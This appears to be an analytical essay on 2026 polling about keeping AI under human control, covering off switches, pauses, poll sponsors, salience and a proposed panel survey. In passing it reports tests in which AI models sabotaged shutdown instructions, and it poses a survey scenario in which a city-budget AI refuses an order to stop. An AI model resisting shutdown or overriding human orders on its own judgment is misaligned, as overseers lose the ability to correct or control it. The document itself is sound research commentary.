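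Support for the ban fell by about two-thirds when the AI Policy Institute offered safety standards as the alternative instead of no regulation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% of adults preferred to slow development, so more than three-quarters wanted either a slowdown or a stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported from its own September poll that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

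Support for AI rulers shrank in the same way when CIP's ninth Global Dialogue offered a list of alternatives. Yes-or-no questions about bold proposals draw yes answers from people who would prefer something milder. If that is a reason to discount the high figures for government by AI, it is also a reason to discount the 68% for a pause. Support for some form of oversight depends much less on wording. The AI Policy Institute asked about it in eight ways, and between 59% and 78% chose oversight each time.

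In the Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters, 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognition and resists human attempts to shut it down. That ban would rule out a sovereign AI, at least a very capable one. But the bill also included a temporary pause on advanced AI, so the poll doesn't show how many respondents cared about shutdown in particular.

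### Who paid for the polls

Some of the organisations behind these figures campaign on the issue. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It also helps fund CIP. The AI Policy Institute describes its polling as independent, but it argues for binding rules on advanced AI. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, was testing a bill by two progressive politicians. The Heartland Institute, which also has an agenda, sponsored the Rasmussen Reports poll on giving AI control of public policy.

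Sponsors can influence a poll's results without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and the answer options, but news organisations and universities with no campaign to promote found similar majorities. AP-NORC's 8 in 10 and Quinnipiac's 86% are about as high as the AI Policy Institute's figures. Results differ more on support for a pause. Quinnipiac, which offered a middle option, found half the support that campaigners found with yes-or-no questions, but the AI Policy Institute found even less when it offered one. The answer options therefore seem to matter more than who paid for the poll.

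Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In November 2026 the research company Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians called the threat of losing control of AI real", 2026) reports that 18% called the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified, a total of 59%, although the newspaper wrote "more than 60%". Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated. The question offered both answers, which limits acquiescence, but it asked what people fear, not what they want done about it.

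Older Russians were more worried than younger ones, with 68% of those over 60 worried compared with 49% of those under 30. In the United States, the age pattern depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for an off switch was lower among voters under 35, at 74%. Young Americans may be unhappy with the pace of change but less worried than older Americans about being unable to shut AI down.

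### Who would hold the switch

The phrase "human control" doesn't specify which humans would have control. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More of its respondents worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents doing so on their own (33%).

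An off switch reassures a person with these worries only if someone she trusts controls it. A president who can shut down a benefits system can also threaten to do so unless it favours his voters. Bryson Gillette's respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to determine how to develop advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth overall, but first among the least informed respondents.

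Who controls the off switch matters most for people who favour AI because they dislike politicians. They may want a switch but not want politicians to have it. If the AI Policy Institute had asked about an off switch controlled by the president, or by the company that built the system, agreement might have been well below 86% and might have split along party lines.

The Rutgers survey gives some reason to expect such a split. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while the national figure had hardly moved. In between, a Republican president had replaced a Democratic one. Supporters of the party in power may be more confident in AI because they trust the people overseeing it, though the researchers did not test this explanation. The experiment on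 interest rates suggested the opposite, but it offered the algorithm as an alternative to the other party's appointee. The Rutgers question offered no such alternative, and people may have pictured AI controlled by whoever was in power.

Views on regulation did not reverse. In August 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. People can agree that somebody should control AI but disagree about who is fit to do it.

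### Whether people expect a switch to work

Many people who want control also expect to lose it. Bryson Gillette also polled 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, and 58% opposed companies building it. The share who expected little or no control but did not oppose building it could be anywhere from 3% to 42%, depending on how far the two answers overlap. Some of these people were probably undecided, and others may think that nobody can stop the companies. But the group also includes anyone who would willingly live under an AI that humans cannot control, so the pollster should publish its size.

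People also worry about a loss of control that shutting down AI would not reverse. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 62% of Americans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The share was 67% among those under 50, who probably use AI more.

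Others may assume that an off switch already exists. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, fewer than half of respondents knew that AI systems can already act to prevent people from shutting them down. The AI Policy Institute cites controlled tests in which leading models sabotaged instructions to shut down. A respondent who has never heard of this may agree to an off switch without thinking it would be hard to provide. Her answer would be sincere, but it would not show how she would choose between a more capable AI that might resist shutdown and a less capable one that would not.

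### How many people hold both views

Some simple arithmetic shows that wanting control and believing in AI's competence must often go together. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 37 think AI would decide better than politicians and 86 want an off switch. Only 14 do not want the switch. Even if all 14 are among the 37, the other 23 hold both views:

37 + 86 − 100 = 23

At least 62% of those who think AI would decide better (23 of 37) also want to be able to shut it down. If the two opinions are unrelated, the figure is about 32 of 37.

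But the 37% and the 86% come from different samples. CIP's participants are mostly young and come from dozens of countries, while the AI Policy Institute surveyed American voters of all ages. If only 74% of CIP's participants wanted an off switch, the same share as among American voters under 35, the minimum would fall to 11 people in 100. The two questions were also about different things, since "the most powerful AI systems" might not include one that decides community matters.

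Comparisons within one sample avoid the problem, although the available ones use weaker questions:

| Opinion about AI | Opinion about control | Same sample? | Minimum holding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would decide better than representatives (37%) | There should be a guaranteed off switch (86%) | No | 23% |
| AI should control most public policy (41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39) | There should be a guaranteed off switch (74% of likely voters under 35) | No | 15% |
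| AI should override rules or authorities (28%) | There should be a guaranteed off switch (86%) | No | 14% |
| AI would decide better than representatives (38%) | AI agents should ask before acting (about 80%) | Yes, CIP's sixth round | About 18% |
| AI will act in the public interest (46%) | Did not allow AI an unsupervised final decision on parole (over 90%) | Yes, Rutgers | 36% |

The last row is the most informative. Nearly half of American adults are confident that AI will act in the public interest, yet more than three-quarters of that group did not say that it could decide on parole without supervision. The same holds for each of the other four decisions in the Rutgers survey. Most Americans who are confident in AI thus also insist on human supervision. However, people can be confident in AI's intentions without thinking it decides better than an official, and they are especially reluctant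 to trust machines with parole.

No row rules out a sizeable group who would accept an AI that nobody can stop. In the first row, up to 14 of the 37 could be unwilling to ask for an off switch. Only 6% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents disagreed with the statement, so a few of the 14 might oppose a switch and the rest might be unsure.

### How much people care

Opinions on control also differ in salience, or how much they matter to voters when deciding whom to support. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of those polled, 25% thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

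The same people answered both questions, so the overlap can be measured directly. Of the 27% who thought extinction likely, roughly 1 in 14 (about 2% of all respondents) also named AI as a top issue. Among the other 73%, about 1 in 18 did. Given the rounding, those two shares may be equal. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make hardly any difference to whether a voter treats AI as a priority.

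"Don't care" is too strong, however. A voter can name only two issues, and someone struggling to pay her rent may choose prices and wages even though extinction alarms her. Others may think that no politician can prevent it. Many of the 27% may also not hold the belief firmly. The share of people who seem alarmed varies a good deal with the wording: 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction in the ABC and Washington Post poll, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival in Quinnipiac's.

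If voters who expect extinction don't rank AI highly as an issue, voters who only want an off switch probably rank it even lower. An official who bought a system whose decisions couldn't practically be reversed would then go against the wishes of more than 80% of the public but lose few votes. Control could pass to AI this way despite large majorities against it. Mousicos suggested before the midterm elections of November 2026 that fear of AI could influence the results, but a 6% share makes that unlikely unless a race is close or the fear is tied to a local dispute, such as one over a data centre.

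Voters can also come to care about an issue quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how badly the ruling would hurt Republicans in 2022. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue. If an AI system wrongly stopped benefits for thousands of families and officials could not restore them, many people might start voting on a preference that had not affected their vote before.

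### Asking the same people both questions

A panel survey, in which researchers interview the same people several times, could settle most of this. About 4,000 people would first say whether AI or their elected representatives would make better decisions, or that they had no opinion. Later in the interview, they would read about an AI that sets their city's budget. A person or body orders it to stop, but the AI calculates that stopping would leave the city worse off. Respondents would say whether it should obey.

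The researchers would randomly vary who gives the order: the city council, a court, the company that built the system, or the residents in a referendum. If 37% think AI would decide better, about 370 of them would read each version, with a margin of error of about five points. If nearly all of them want the AI to obey whoever gives the order, people who rate AI's competence highly do not want an AI sovereign. If they want it to obey a referendum but not the council, they object to politicians and want other people to hold the power to override AI. If a third of those reading each version want it to refuse, about 12% of the public would accept an AI that humans cannot correct. That is less than half of CIP's 28%, but the evidence for it would be much stronger.

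The order of the questions matters, because people who have just said that AI would decide better may feel obliged to be consistent. Half of the sample should therefore answer the question about stopping the AI first. The researchers should also test two versions of that question, one in which stopping the AI has no drawbacks and one in which it delays benefit payments by a month. The fall in support between the two would show how much inconvenience people would tolerate to keep the power that most of them say they want.

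Six months later, the same people would answer again and also choose between two imaginary candidates for mayor who differ on whether the council may switch the AI off. Officials have to take a voter's opinion seriously if the voter wants the AI to obey in both interviews, or to refuse in both, and picks a candidate partly for that reason.
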